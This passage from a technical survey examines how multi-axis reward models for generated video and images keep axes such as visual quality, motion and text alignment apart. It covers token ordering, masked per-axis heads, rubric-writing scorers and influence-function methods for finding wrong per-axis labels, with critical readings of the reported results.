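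The backbone uses causal attention, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The features of the visual-quality and motion-quality tokens therefore contain nothing about the prompt, and their scores don't depend on it. The text-alignment token can draw on both the video and the prompt. All three tokens share one linear layer, which turns each token's features into a score.

This order blocks only the influence of the prompt. The motion-quality token comes after the visual-quality token, so visual quality can still affect the motion score. The axes can also interfere through the shared backbone. The annotators saw the prompt, so a poor match to it may have lowered some of their visual-quality labels. The model cannot use the prompt to reproduce that bias, but the bias still adds noise to training.

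Liu and colleagues compared this design with a model that reads all three scores from the last token, using the tie-aware loss for both. The table shows their accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, in per cent.

| | Last token | Separate tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without ties** | | | |
| Overall | 73.39 | 73.59 | +0.20 |
| Visual quality | 76.31 | 75.66 | -0.65 |
| Motion quality | 72.40 | 74.70 | +2.30 |
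| Text alignment | 72.12 | 72.20 | +0.08 |
| **With ties** | | | |
| Overall | 61.50 | 61.26 | -0.24 |
| Visual quality | 60.52 | 59.68 | -0.84 |
| Motion quality | 64.64 | 66.03 | +1.39 |
| Text alignment | 53.55 | 53.80 | +0.25 |

The paper concludes that separate tokens improve performance, but only motion quality clearly got better. Based on the earlier estimates of how common ties are, its gain with ties excluded is about 250 pairs. Visual quality, which should also have benefited from hiding the prompt, got worse by about 90 pairs, perhaps because the prompt sometimes matters for visual quality. For example, blur is a fault in most clips, but not if the prompt asks for a dreamlike haze. The loss is also small enough to be variation between training runs.

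The comparison changes two things at once, since each axis gets its own token and two of the tokens no longer have access to the prompt. A version with three separate tokens after the prompt would show which change matters. The results on GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of older videos, offer a hint. Accuracy without ties rose from 70.89% to 72.89%, and Liu and colleagues used only the text-alignment score there. If they did so for both versions, the improvement cannot come from hiding the prompt, because that score depends on the prompt in both.

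Accuracy is also an indirect measure of leakage. Causal attention guarantees that the visual score doesn't depend on the prompt, but these figures don't show how much the last-token model's visual score did. Measuring that requires pairing the same video with several prompts, as a later section describes.

### Pairs that differ on one axis

In the sharpness head example, the problem starts in the data, because how well each clip matches the prompt helps predict which one is sharper. It would stop helping if the two clips in each training pair matched the prompt equally well. Peng, Zhang and colleagues built a reward model around such pairs in *ReWorld* (January 2026).

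Their model, HERO, scores videos of robots handling objects. Its four axes are physical realism, the plausibility of the robot's own movements, task completion and visual quality. GPT-4o produced the training labels by rating about 20,000 videos from 1 to 6 on each axis, using a separate prompt for each. Separate prompts reduced the halo effect in Sunkavalli's test of essay grading.

#### Choosing the pairs

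For each axis, an algorithm looks for pairs of videos of the same task whose scores differ by more than a threshold of at least 2 points on that axis and by less than a threshold of at most 0.5 on every other axis. GPT-4o gives only whole-number scores, so the two videos in a pair have identical scores on the other three axes. The search produced about 195,000 pairs: 60,000 for task completion, 55,000 for physical realism, 50,000 for the robot's movements and 30,000 for visual quality.

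The two dog clips would not qualify, because each is better than the other on some axes. Peng and colleagues thus avoid conflicting pairs in this part of the data. The two axes still get different labels, because a pair with a winner on physical realism is a tie on visual quality.

The method relies heavily on GPT-4o's scores, and its filter may select for some of GPT-4o's mistakes. Suppose two videos are equally good, but GPT-4o wrongly gives one of them a low score for physical realism. Their scores now differ on one axis and match on the other three, so the pair passes the filter. Selecting such pairs can therefore raise the share of wrong labels on that axis.

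#### Training one head at a time

Each axis has its own head, and a mask determines which pairs train it. For axis $k$, let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between GPT-4o's scores for the two videos. The loss is

$$L_D = \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\left[W_k\, M_k\, L_{\mathrm{BT}}\big(R_k(v_A), R_k(v_B)\big)\right]$$

where $v_A$ is the better video on the axis for which the algorithm chose the pair. The mask $M_k$ is 1 if $|\Delta_k|$ is greater than 0.2 and 0 otherwise. A pair chosen for physical realism has a difference of zero on the other axes, so it trains only the physical-realism head. Without the mask, it would also teach the visual-quality head that the more realistic video looks better.

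The weight $W_k$ is $|\Delta_k|$, or $2|\Delta_k|$ if the pair came from the search for single-axis differences. A pair from that search with a 3-point gap has a weight of 6, compared with 1 for an ordinary pair with a 1-point gap.

The pair selection and the mask help because they give each head labels that the other axes cannot explain. Peng and colleagues present this scheme as a way to prevent interference between gradients, but they froze the backbone, so the heads could not have interfered with one another.

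#### Heads at different depths

The heads also take features from different layers of the backbone, InternVideo2. Early layers tend to represent details such as edges and small movements, while later ones represent objects and events. The table shows where each head gets its features and how often it agreed with human judgements on a test set of 300 videos that five experts had annotated.

| Axis | Source of the features | Accuracy |
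|---|---|---|
| Physical realism | Layer 8 | 79.1% |
| Robot's movements | Layer 16 | 87.2% |
| Task completion | Layer 32 | 81.3% |
| Visual quality | Final output | 84.6% |

According to the paper, accuracy fell by 12.5% when all the heads used the final layer, but its ablation table omits this result. The choice of layer for each axis is based mostly on reasoning. Physical realism uses the earliest layer and has the lowest accuracy. A later layer might suit it better, because detecting that a cup has passed through a table requires recognising both objects.

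It is also unclear whether the task-completion head receives the robot's instruction. The loss writes each score as a function of the video alone, but the algorithm that trains the generator also lists the instruction as an input. If the heads receive only the video, context leakage is impossible, but the task-completion head has to infer the task from the video.

#### The loss on the combined score

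Training the heads separately can leave their scores on different scales. If the physical-realism scores range from 0.1 to 0.2 and the task scores from 1 to 5, the task score will dominate any sum. Peng and colleagues therefore added a Bradley-Terry loss on the weighted total:

$$L_O = L_{\mathrm{BT}}\Big(\sum_k w_k R_k(v_A),\ \sum_k w_k R_k(v_B)\Big), \qquad L = 0.6\,L_D + 0.4\,L_O$$

The combined score weights task completion at 0.4, the robot's movements at 0.3, physical realism at 0.2 and visual quality at 0.1. Another 40,000 pairs serve mainly to train this score. Half of these pairs contain very different videos, and the other half contain similar ones.

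This loss encourages a common scale but does not enforce one, since many combinations of axis scores give the same total. Like any loss on an overall label, it also pushes every head towards the overall winner, which partly undoes the separation that the masked loss creates. With these weights, it pushes the task head four times as strongly as the visual-quality head.

Both losses seem to matter. The full model's accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 75.1% without the combined loss and 65.4% without the masked one. The last result is surprising, because a model trained only on the combined score should be good at predicting overall preference. If that model learned only from the 40,000 extra pairs, a shortage of data could explain much of the gap. Equal weighting lowered accuracy to 81.7%. If this means the two losses were weighted equally, a change from 60:40 to 50:50 lowered accuracy by 3.6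 points, which suggests the results are rather noisy.

These ablations report only the accuracy of the combined score. They don't show whether the masked loss made each head better at scoring its own axis, or whether the heads would get conflicting pairs right.

### Naming the axis in the input

A developer can also tell a single scorer which axis to judge, instead of adding a token or a head for each axis. The score becomes $r(x, y, c)$, where $c$ names or describes the axis. MPS, the image reward model from 2024, was an early example. It adds a module to CLIP that takes a short list of words describing the axis, such as terms about light and colour for aesthetics. The module compares these words with the prompt and masks the parts of the prompt that have little to do with the axis. The network can then use different information for each score.

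This makes new axes easy to add, because each one needs only a description and some labels. But the axes share even the output layer, so only the description distinguishes them. The mask also depends on the prompt, so it reduces context leakage but doesn't eliminate it. For example, "sharp" in "a sharp photo of a dog" is relevant to both visual quality and text alignment.

### Routing between experts

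Another way to divide the work is a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router decides how much to use each of several specialised subnetworks. With $g_e$ as the router's weight for expert $e$ and $f_e$ as that expert's output, the result is

$$f(x, y) = \sum_e g_e(x, y)\, f_e(x, y)$$

Training changes an expert in proportion to its weight, so an expert with a weight near zero hardly changes. If motion and text alignment rely on different experts, their losses mostly update different parameters.

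MJ-VIDEO (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to video rewards. It divides five broad aspects (alignment, safety, fineness, coherence and consistency, and bias and fairness) into 28 narrower criteria. The model selects experts according to the prompt and the video.

Routing of this kind can adapt the judgement to the prompt, for example by giving more weight to movement when the prompt describes a chase. But a router that receives only the prompt and the video will choose the same experts for visual quality as for text alignment, because its inputs are the same for both. To separate the axes, the developer has to give the router the name of the axis, use a different router for each axis, or assign the experts to axes in advance.

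### Axis scores written as text

Some recent reward models have no scoring heads and write their scores as part of a text. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) trained models of this kind for image generation and image editing. Given a prompt and two images, RubricRM first writes a rubric with three to five axes, a weight for each and a description of what the scores mean. It then discusses both images on each axis and scores them from 0 to 4. The image with the higher weighted total wins.

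The axes depend on the prompt. A poster may get an axis for the accuracy of its text, and a portrait may get one for anatomy. This makes the judgement more relevant, but a developer who wants to track one axis across all outputs cannot count on every rubric to include it.

#### Where the axis labels come from

People supplied only the overall preferences in RubricRM's training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro was told which image people had preferred, and it generated the rubrics and the axis scores. Kan and colleagues discarded any example in which the weighted total contradicted the human choice.

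This keeps the overall verdict in line with human judgement, but it may create a halo effect, in which a judge told which image won scores that image higher on every axis because it won. The filter adds to this effect by removing examples in which the losing image did too well. Some conflicts remain, as the example below shows, but their share probably understates how often the axes disagree.

#### Rewarding each axis

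RubricRM first learned to imitate Gemini's texts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it wrote several assessments of the same pair under a fixed rubric, and the training algorithm compared their scores with Gemini's. For axis $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be Gemini's score for image A minus its score for image B, and let $\hat\Delta_i$ be the same difference in RubricRM's scores. The reward is

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i \left(1 - \frac{|\hat\Delta_i - \Delta_i|}{8}\right)$$

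The expression in brackets is 1 when the two differences are equal and falls to 0 when they are as far apart as possible. The factor $\phi_i$ is 1 if both models rank the same image higher or both give a tie, 0.6 if only one gives a tie, and 0.1 if they rank different images higher.

One of the paper's examples has the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot". The table gives the scores for images A and B.

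| Axis | Weight | Gemini | RubricRM | Reward on this axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perspective | 0.4 | 1 and 4 | 0 and 4 | 0.875 |
| Depiction of the theme | 0.3 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 0.0625 |
| Structural integrity | 0.3 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.875 |

The weighted reward is 0.63. Both models chose image B overall, so rewarding only the final answer would have given RubricRM full marks, even though it picked the wrong winner on the theme.

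Although the reward has a separate term for each axis, the training signal does not stay separate. The algorithm, GRPO, samples eight assessments of each pair and converts the reward of each into an advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

The advantage applies to the whole assessment. If the group's average reward were 0.5, the assessment in the table would have a positive advantage, and training would make all of its scores more likely, including the wrong theme scores. Assessments that get the theme right will receive higher rewards on average, so the model can still learn from the mistake. But the signal is noisier than in HERO, where an error on one axis changes only that axis's head.

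Most of RubricRM's improvement came from imitation. On MMRB2, a benchmark of image preferences, the nine-billion-parameter version's score rose from 66.9% to 70.3% after the first stage, imitation, and to 72.0% after the second. A model that learned to predict only the human choice, without a rubric, reached 66.4%, so the rubrics seem to help with overall preference. It is unclear how much the axis-by-axis reward contributed, because Kan and colleagues did not compare it with a simpler reward for the final answer.

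#### How one written score affects the next

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The probability of a list of axis scores is therefore

$$P(s_1, \dots, s_N \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, the images and the rubric (leaving out the written comments, which also carry over). By the time the model scores text alignment, it may already have written that a clip's coat texture flickers and given the clip a 1 for visual quality.

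An earlier score can sway a later one even if the model makes good use of its training data. Suppose the image that wins on the first axis also wins on the second in 80% of the training examples. Once the model has written that A won on the first axis, the odds that A wins on the second are 4 to 1. If the images favour B on that axis by 3 to 1, the combined odds are still 4 to 3 for A. Relying on the earlier score improves accuracy on average but causes errors on conflicting pairs, which are the cases that separate scores are meant to capture. The halo in Gemini's labels would make the problem worse by strengthening the link between axes.

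The effect also depends on the order in which the axes are scored, because the first score cannot be influenced by later ones. Kan and colleagues did not measure it. Shuffling the axes in the rubric and seeing whether the scores change would be a simple check.

### One written axis at a time

*RewardVerse*, published in September 2026, avoids this problem between axes by asking about only one axis at a time. Each query consists of the axis name and the prompt. The model first writes a rubric without seeing the video, dividing the axis into weighted themes with tips for judging them. The same model then scores the video on each theme. Scores for other axes never appear in the text, but earlier theme scores could still affect later ones if the model gives them all in one response.

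The scorer does not simply write down a number. At each place where a score belongs, the method takes the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5 and calculates their average:

$$c = \sum_{v=1}^{5} v\, P(v)$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5, the score is 4.2, whereas a written answer would most likely be 4. In a test with a rubric, before any training, written scores separated only 76 of 240 pairs of videos and left the rest tied, while scores from the probabilities separated all 240.

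Unlike RubricRM, *RewardVerse* learned from human judgements of each axis, with 30 pairs for each of 16 axes. Training has two stages. The scorer first learns with fixed rubrics, and its reward is $\sigma(S_w - S_l)$, where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are its scores for the better and the worse video. An additional loss keeps the gap close to the gap between the human ratings:

$$L_{\mathrm{cal}} = \frac{\big|(S_w - S_l) - \Delta\big|}{4}$$

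Here $\Delta$ is the human gap. In the second stage, the rubric writer receives the same kind of reward when its rubric leads the scorer to separate the two videos correctly. The scorer now trains only on the gap loss, because it could otherwise raise the reward just by exaggerating every difference.

The full method's average correlation with human ratings over the 16 axes was 0.530. The average was 0.456 without the second stage, 0.431 without the first, and 0.439 for a model trained on the same 480 pairs without rubrics. These correlations compare each axis score with human ratings on that axis, so they are more direct evidence about the axis scores than RubricRM's results on overall preference.

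*RewardVerse* makes the opposite choice to VideoReward on context leakage and uses the prompt to help shape the rubric for every axis. The visual quality criteria can then allow for grain when a prompt asks for grainy old film. But a prompt about a dog could also produce a theme such as "the dog's fur is detailed", and a sharp video of a cat would then lose marks for visual quality because it shows the wrong animal. Training partly discourages this by rewarding themes that resemble those in the fixed rubrics for the same axis.

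Naming the axis also lets the model be used on axes it was not trained on. On VideoGen-RewardBench, *RewardVerse* picked the video with better text alignment in 62.3% of the pairs without ties, although it was not trained on that axis. VideoReward, which was trained on text alignment labels, reached 72.2%.

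## Finding labels that are wrong on one axis only

Separate losses and heads cannot correct a wrong label, such as the lowest mark for text alignment that the annoyed annotator gave clip B in the first section. The clip's other labels may be correct, so a developer has to find the one that is wrong. Wang and colleagues look for such labels by estimating, for each axis separately, how strongly each clip affects the model's loss on that same clip.

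They worked with VideoFeedback, the dataset behind *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Twenty raters marked 33,600 generated videos as bad (1), average (2) or good (3) on each of the five axes. He, Jiang and colleagues later raised some of the best marks to 4 and added 4,000 real videos with a 4 on every axis. Each rater marked between 1,000 and 2,000 videos, so most videos can have had only one rater, with no second rating to correct a mistake.

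Text alignment seems to have been especially hard to rate. In a trial with 100 videos, raters' marks for text alignment matched 57% of the time, and kappa was only 0.13, compared with 0.57 for dynamic degree. He and colleagues acknowledge that some annotations contain errors.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique from statistics to modern machine learning. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss $R$ over $N$ examples. Now add $\epsilon$ times the loss on one example, $z$. At the new minimum, the gradient is zero again:

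$$\nabla R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z; \theta) = 0$$

Close to $\hat\theta$, the gradient $\nabla R(\theta)$ is approximately $H(\theta - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The loss on another example, $z'$, therefore changes at the rate

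$$\frac{dL(z')}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Removing $z$ from the data corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$. Wang and colleagues drop the minus sign, so a positive influence means giving $z$ more weight would lower the loss on $z'$. When $z$ and $z'$ are the same example, the influence is called self-influence.

Suppose a model gives every clip the same score, $\theta$, and its loss is half the squared error. Of 100 clips, 99 have a rating of 4 and one has a rating of 1. The best score is 3.97, and the Hessian is 1. For the odd clip, the gradient is $3.97 - 1 = 2.97$, so the formula predicts that removing it would raise the score by 0.0297. The true change is 0.03. The odd clip's self-influence is $2.97^2$, or about 8.8, compared with 0.0009 for each of the others.

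The odd label has high self-influence because nothing else in the data pulls the score towards it, so self-influence can reveal wrong labels. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced an approximation called TracIn, tested this by mislabelling 10% of the training examples and checking how many of them ranked near the top by self-influence. But a correct label can also have high self-influence. If the odd clip really is the only bad one, its rating of 1 is correct, even though its self-influence is still 8.8.

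An earlier paper, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), applied influence functions to reward models for language and found that they could detect labellers' biases in preference data. Wang and colleagues add a separate influence calculation for each axis.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss, which is not true of an eight-billion-parameter network after one epoch of fine-tuning. Koh and Liang found that the estimates could still be informative when their assumptions failed. In that case, the estimates are better suited to ranking examples than to predicting exact changes.

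### One entry for each pair of axes

With several axes, the gradient of the total loss is the sum of the axes' gradients, each multiplied by its loss weight $\lambda_k$. Putting that sum into both places in the influence formula gives

$$I(z, z') = \Big(\sum_j \lambda_j \nabla L_j(z')\Big)^{\!\top} H^{-1} \Big(\sum_k \lambda_k \nabla L_k(z)\Big) = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_{jk}$$

$$\phi_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k\, \nabla L_j(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_k(z)$$

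The entries $\phi_{jk}$ form a $K \times K$ matrix, so five axes give 25 entries. Each entry estimates how the training clip's label on axis $k$ affects the loss on axis $j$ for the other clip. The diagonal entries cover effects within a single axis, and the rest cover effects between axes, such as the effect of a text-alignment label on the visual-quality loss.

The two gradients from the section on shared networks, $(1, 0)$ for visual quality and $(-0.5, 1)$ for text alignment, make a small example. If both come from the same clip, the weights are 1 and the Hessian is the identity matrix, the entries are

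| | Visual label | Text label |
|---|---|---|
| **Visual loss** | 1 | -0.5 |
| **Text loss** | -0.5 | 1.25 |

The entries add up to 1.25, which is also the text label's influence on its own loss. The two negative entries cancel the visual label's influence on its own loss, so the total doesn't reflect it.

To look for bad labels, Wang and colleagues keep only the diagonal of each clip's self-influence matrix. Leaving out the fixed weights, the score for clip $z$ on axis $k$ is

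$$S_k(z) = \nabla L_k(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_k(z)$$

### The shortcut

Computing this for every parameter of the network would be very expensive, so Wang and colleagues consider only the last layer. There, the score for axis $k$ is $w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is the clip's feature vector and $w_k$ holds that axis's weights. Let $r_k$ be the error, the model's score minus the rating. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient with respect to $w_k$ is $r_k h$. They also replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves

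$$S_k(z) \approx \lVert r_k h \rVert^2 = r_k^2\, \lVert h \rVert^2$$

This is the squared error times the squared length of the feature vector. Both are available as soon as the model has scored the clip, so computing gradients is unnecessary.

All five axes of a clip share the same feature length, so the axis with the largest error always has the highest self-influence within that clip. Between clips, the method ranks labels by their error, adjusted for feature length. If feature lengths hardly vary, this ranking is almost the same as sorting by loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) prefers self-influence to simple measures such as loss because self-influence has a firmer theoretical basis, but the shortcut loses much of that basis.

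Leaving out the Hessian can change the ranking. As Koh and Liang explain, the Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples resist a change. Suppose one feature is common, with an average square of 4 across the dataset, and another is rare, with an average square of 0.25. One clip has features $(2, 0)$, another has $(0, 1)$, and the model's error is 1 on both. Without the Hessian, their self-influences are 4 and 1. With it, assuming the two features are uncorrelated, they are $4/4 = 1$ and $1/0.25 = 4$. The clip with the rare feature now ranks higher because few other clips constrain that feature's weight.

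Including the Hessian would not be very difficult in the last layer. With squared error, it is the average of $hh^\top$ over the training clips, which is the same for every axis, and an ordinary computer could invert it at 4,096 features. It is unclear whether this would improve the filter, partly because giving rare features more influence might also flag more unusual but correct examples. On preference data, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found that plain gradient similarity was better than a fuller influence estimate at finding helpful examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones. That test used a single small dataset and measured influence on other examples, so it is only indirect evidence.

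### How a total hides a bad label

Each axis has its own weights in the last layer, so the off-diagonal entries there are zero. If the axes are weighted equally, a clip's total self-influence is the sum of its five scores.

Suppose the model scores clip B's text alignment at 2.5, the annoyed annotator gave it a 1, and the model's other four scores are exactly right. For another clip, the model is off by 0.8 on every axis. If both feature vectors have length 1, the results are

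| | Error on text | Error on each other axis | Text self-influence | Total self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip B | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Other clip | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 3.20 |

A filter that looks at text alone would pick clip B, but one that uses the total would remove the other clip first, although none of that clip's labels is off by a full point.

A total can also hide a bad label when errors are typically larger on some axes than on others. If squared errors average 1 on text alignment but 0.1 on visual quality, a squared error of 1 is ordinary for text alignment and extreme for visual quality, yet it adds the same amount to the total. Ranking each axis separately avoids this problem too.

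Wang and colleagues plotted the clips' self-influence on one axis against another. Most clips with a high value on one axis had a low value on the other, so the points formed an L shape. Some clips with an unusually high value on a single axis also had a low total. The L shape alone is not very surprising, since most squared errors are small and a few are very large, and two unrelated sets of such numbers would produce a similar plot.

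### Pruning and reweighting

The pruning method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on all the data.
2. Use it to score every training clip, and calculate the clip's self-influence on each axis.
3. On each axis, flag the clips with the highest self-influence, for example the top 0.5%.
4. Remove every clip with a flag on any axis, and train a new model on the rest.

Flagging 0.5% of the roughly 36,900 training clips gives about 185 clips per axis. Together, the five sets contain about 790 distinct clips, or 2.14% of the total. That figure would be 0.5% if the sets were identical and about 2.48% if they were independent, so the sets are mostly different but overlap much more than they would by chance. The first two axes in the count share about 44 clips, compared with about one expected by chance. Feature length probably explains some of this overlap, because a long feature vector raises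 a clip's self-influence on all five axes.

Pruning removes the whole clip, even if only one of its labels looks suspicious. Pruning at 0.5% therefore discards some 3,000 unflagged labels along with about 920 flagged ones. A developer could instead leave out only the flagged label and keep training on the clip's other four, much as HERO's mask restricts each pair to certain heads.

The reweighting method keeps every clip but gives doubtful labels less weight. For clip $i$ and axis $k$, it first measures how far the self-influence is from that axis's average, in standard deviations, and then converts the result into a weight:

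$$\hat S_{ik} = \frac{S_k(z_i) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad w_{ik} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat S_{ik}/\tau}}$$

Finally, it rescales all the weights to average 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight falls as self-influence rises. Wang and colleagues used $\tau = 1$, which gives a label with average self-influence a weight of 0.5 before rescaling. That weight falls to 0.12 at two standard deviations above the average and 0.007 at five.

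Clip B's text label would therefore count for less, while its visual-quality label would keep its weight. Some other schemes make the weights within a clip add up to a fixed number, so reducing one increases the others. Because self-influence here is mostly squared error, the method resembles robust regression, an older family of techniques that limits the effect of data points far from the fitted line.

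### Results on VideoFeedback

The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The baseline is the model with equal loss weights from the section on shared networks, where the other loss-weighting methods did not improve the average.

| Axis | Baseline | Pruning by total influence | Pruning by per-axis loss | Pruning by per-axis influence | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
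| Visual quality | 81.16 | 80.46 | 81.36 | 82.62 | 82.24 |
| Temporal consistency | 73.55 | 72.93 | 74.15 | 75.09 | 74.24 |
| Dynamic degree | 57.08 | 57.24 | 57.93 | 59.26 | 57.59 |
| Text alignment | 50.61 | 50.18 | 50.76 | 51.58 | 52.49 |
| Factual consistency | 78.91 | 78.20 | 79.18 | 79.28 | 80.36 |
| **Average** | **68.26** | **67.80** | **68.67** | **69.57** | **69.38** |

Pruning by total influence made the model slightly worse, while pruning by either per-axis ranking improved it. Pruning by the model's uncertainty on each axis also lowered the average, to 67.49, so looking at the axes separately is not enough if the measure is poor.

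Per-axis influence produced modest gains, about 1.3 points from pruning and 1.1 from reweighting. The standard deviation across repeat runs was 0.24 for temporal consistency, 0.43 for text alignment and 0.61 for dynamic degree, and the difference between two single runs varies about 1.4 times as much. Given that variation, pruning clearly helped with temporal consistency and probably with dynamic degree. Its gain of 0.97 on text alignment is less certain, and its gain of 0.37 on factual consistency could easily be chance.

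The repeat runs do not measure the uncertainty from the small test set. With 760 videos, a correlation of about 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Comparing two models on the same videos cancels only part of this error.

Per-axis loss comes within 0.9 points of per-axis influence, and the two rankings differ only in feature length. Feature length may be informative, for instance by marking clips that affect the head unusually strongly. But Wang and colleagues do not report how much it varies or how many clips both methods flag, so it is hard to tell why feature length would account for two-thirds of the improvement.

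#### Choosing the fraction to prune

VideoFeedback has no official validation set, so Wang and colleagues set aside 40% of the test videos, about 304, to choose the fraction to prune. They do not say whether the scores in the main comparison exclude these videos. If the scores include them, pruning had a small advantage because the fraction was chosen to suit some of the test videos.

The best pruning fraction also differed between axes, at 0.1% for visual quality and text alignment and 0.5% for the other three. It is unclear from the paper whether a single model used both fractions or the reported scores come from different models. If they come from different models, no single model achieved the average of 69.57. At the largest fractions tested, performance fell below the baseline, presumably because the filter had started to remove useful clips.

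Reweighting avoids these doubts because it used one temperature for all axes and did not tune it on the test data. It worked about equally well at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 5, with averages between 69.3 and 69.5. At a temperature of 5, a label two standard deviations above the average still has 80% of an average label's weight, so most of the benefit probably comes from the few most extreme labels. At 0.1, labels even slightly above the average lose nearly all their weight, and text alignment fell to 49.56, below the baseline.

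#### Other models and data

A second backbone, Idefics2-8B, gave similar results. The average rose from 66.1 to 68.1 with pruning and 68.0 with reweighting. On GenAI-Bench, where the model picks the better of two videos, accuracy rose from 64.27% to 70.16% with pruning and 69.22% with reweighting. These gains are larger than those on VideoFeedback, and GenAI-Bench was not used to choose the fraction to prune.

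However, the baseline seems weak. He and colleagues trained their own version of the model with the same backbone and learning rate, also for one epoch, and reported an average correlation of 75.7 and an accuracy of 78.5% on GenAI-Bench. Wang and colleagues' cleaned model is still well below both figures. Differences in the evaluation, such as the treatment of ties, could explain part of the gap. But the gap is much larger than the gain from cleaning, and a better-trained model might benefit less from cleaning.

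### Are the flagged labels wrong?

Wang and colleagues planted errors to test more directly whether self-influence finds wrong labels, because a better score after pruning does not show that the removed labels were wrong. For each axis, they corrupted 10% of the labels on that axis, left the others unchanged and ranked the labels by self-influence. They then measured AUROC, the chance that a random corrupted label ranks above a random clean one (guessing would give 50%). AUROC was 99.04% for visual quality, 98.35% for temporal consistency, 98.25% for dynamic degree, 95.64% for text alignment and 97.59% for factual consistency.

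These figures are surprisingly high, especially for text alignment, where the model's scores correlate with human ratings at only about 0.5 on the test videos. If the model fitted the training labels just as loosely, and the corrupted labels were random marks from the same scale, the AUROC would be about 60%. If errors are normally distributed, an AUROC of 95.64% requires errors on the corrupted labels to be about 15 times as large as those on the clean ones. Either the model fitted the clean training labels far more closely than the test labels, or the corruption was severe. The paper does not describe how the corrupted labels were chosen.

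Real mistakes are likely to be harder to find than planted ones. The TracIn test replaced each correct label with the wrong answer to which the model gave the highest probability, which made the planted errors more realistic. Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder still to find. If many annotators lower the text mark whenever a clip flickers (a halo effect), the model can learn to do the same. Its error on those labels will then be small, so self-influence will not flag them.

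#### Relabelling

In another test, people re-examined the 1% of clips with the highest self-influence on text alignment, about 370 clips, and corrected the labels they considered wrong. After retraining, the correlation for text alignment rose from 50.61 to 51.62, and the other axes changed by at most 0.32. Pruning gave about the same gain, but relabelling keeps all the clips. There was no comparison with relabelling a random 1% or the 1% with the highest loss, so it is unclear how much the choice of clips mattered.

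Of the re-examined clips, 84.8% originally had the lowest mark for text alignment. Wang and colleagues attribute these low marks to overly strict annotation. In one of their examples, the new inspectors raised the mark of a clip for the prompt "a knight on horse walks through the fog" from 1 to 4.

Part of this pattern would appear even if every label were right. When a model predicts an axis poorly, its scores tend to stay near the middle of the scale. If it gives a clip 2.8, the squared error is 3.24 when the correct label is 1 and 1.44 when the correct label is 4. Clips with the lowest labels therefore make up most of the top of the ranking, because their labels are furthest from the model's usual score.

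Some of the flagged labels may also be correct under the original guidelines. The checklist from He et al. counts a wrong screen ratio as a fault in text alignment. One flagged clip's prompt, which describes a man meditating in the snow, ends with "9:16", a tall portrait format. Ten of the eleven generators in VideoFeedback produced only square or landscape videos, so the clip probably did have the wrong ratio, though a score of 1 still seems harsh for that.

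The new marks may also be too generous. The original raters could give at most a 3, and a 4 was meant for videos close to perfect. Wang and colleagues say that the example clips match "substantial parts" of their prompts, which sounds more like a 2 or a 3. High self-influence can therefore indicate a disagreement about the guidelines as well as a mistake. A developer who finds many such labels may need to clarify the axis definition before correcting them one by one.

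### Influence between axes

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the off-diagonal entries to each axis's score. These entries are zero in the last layer, so the researchers calculated them from the last two layers, which include parameters that all the axes share. The average was lower than with the diagonal alone, both for pruning (69.14 versus 69.57) and for reweighting (68.48 versus 69.38).

The axes may still interact. The sum of a row of the matrix measures how much a training step on the clip would reduce one axis's loss on that clip. In the two-axis example, the rows add up to 0.5 and 0.75, the amounts by which the two losses fell in the section on shared networks. If a wrong text label pushes the backbone against the other axes, the off-diagonal entries are negative and make the label look less suspicious. This interaction can make a row sum a poor detector of bad labels. The comparison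 also changed which layers were used, so the drop may not come from the off-diagonal entries alone.

It may be more useful to measure influence between tasks by its effect on other examples. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each training example affects the validation loss of every task. Adding up each example's effects, removing the most harmful examples and retraining the network raised average accuracy from 91.66% to 93.60% on Office-31, a set of photos of office objects from three sources. With 20% of the training labels corrupted, accuracy rose from 82.28% to 83.85%. On all three image datasets in the paper, this method had the highest average accuracy of the ten compared, which included PCGrad and uncertainty weighting.

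Tu and colleagues' derivation also shows why the last layer is not enough for this purpose, since an example from one task can change another task's own parameters only by first changing the shared ones. Their results do not isolate the contribution of these effects between tasks, and each example in their data belongs to a single task, whereas a video in VideoFeedback has a label on every axis. Still, the results suggest a different way to test reward models, by checking whether a clip's text label makes the visual-quality scores of other clips worse.

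### Correct labels on conflicting clips

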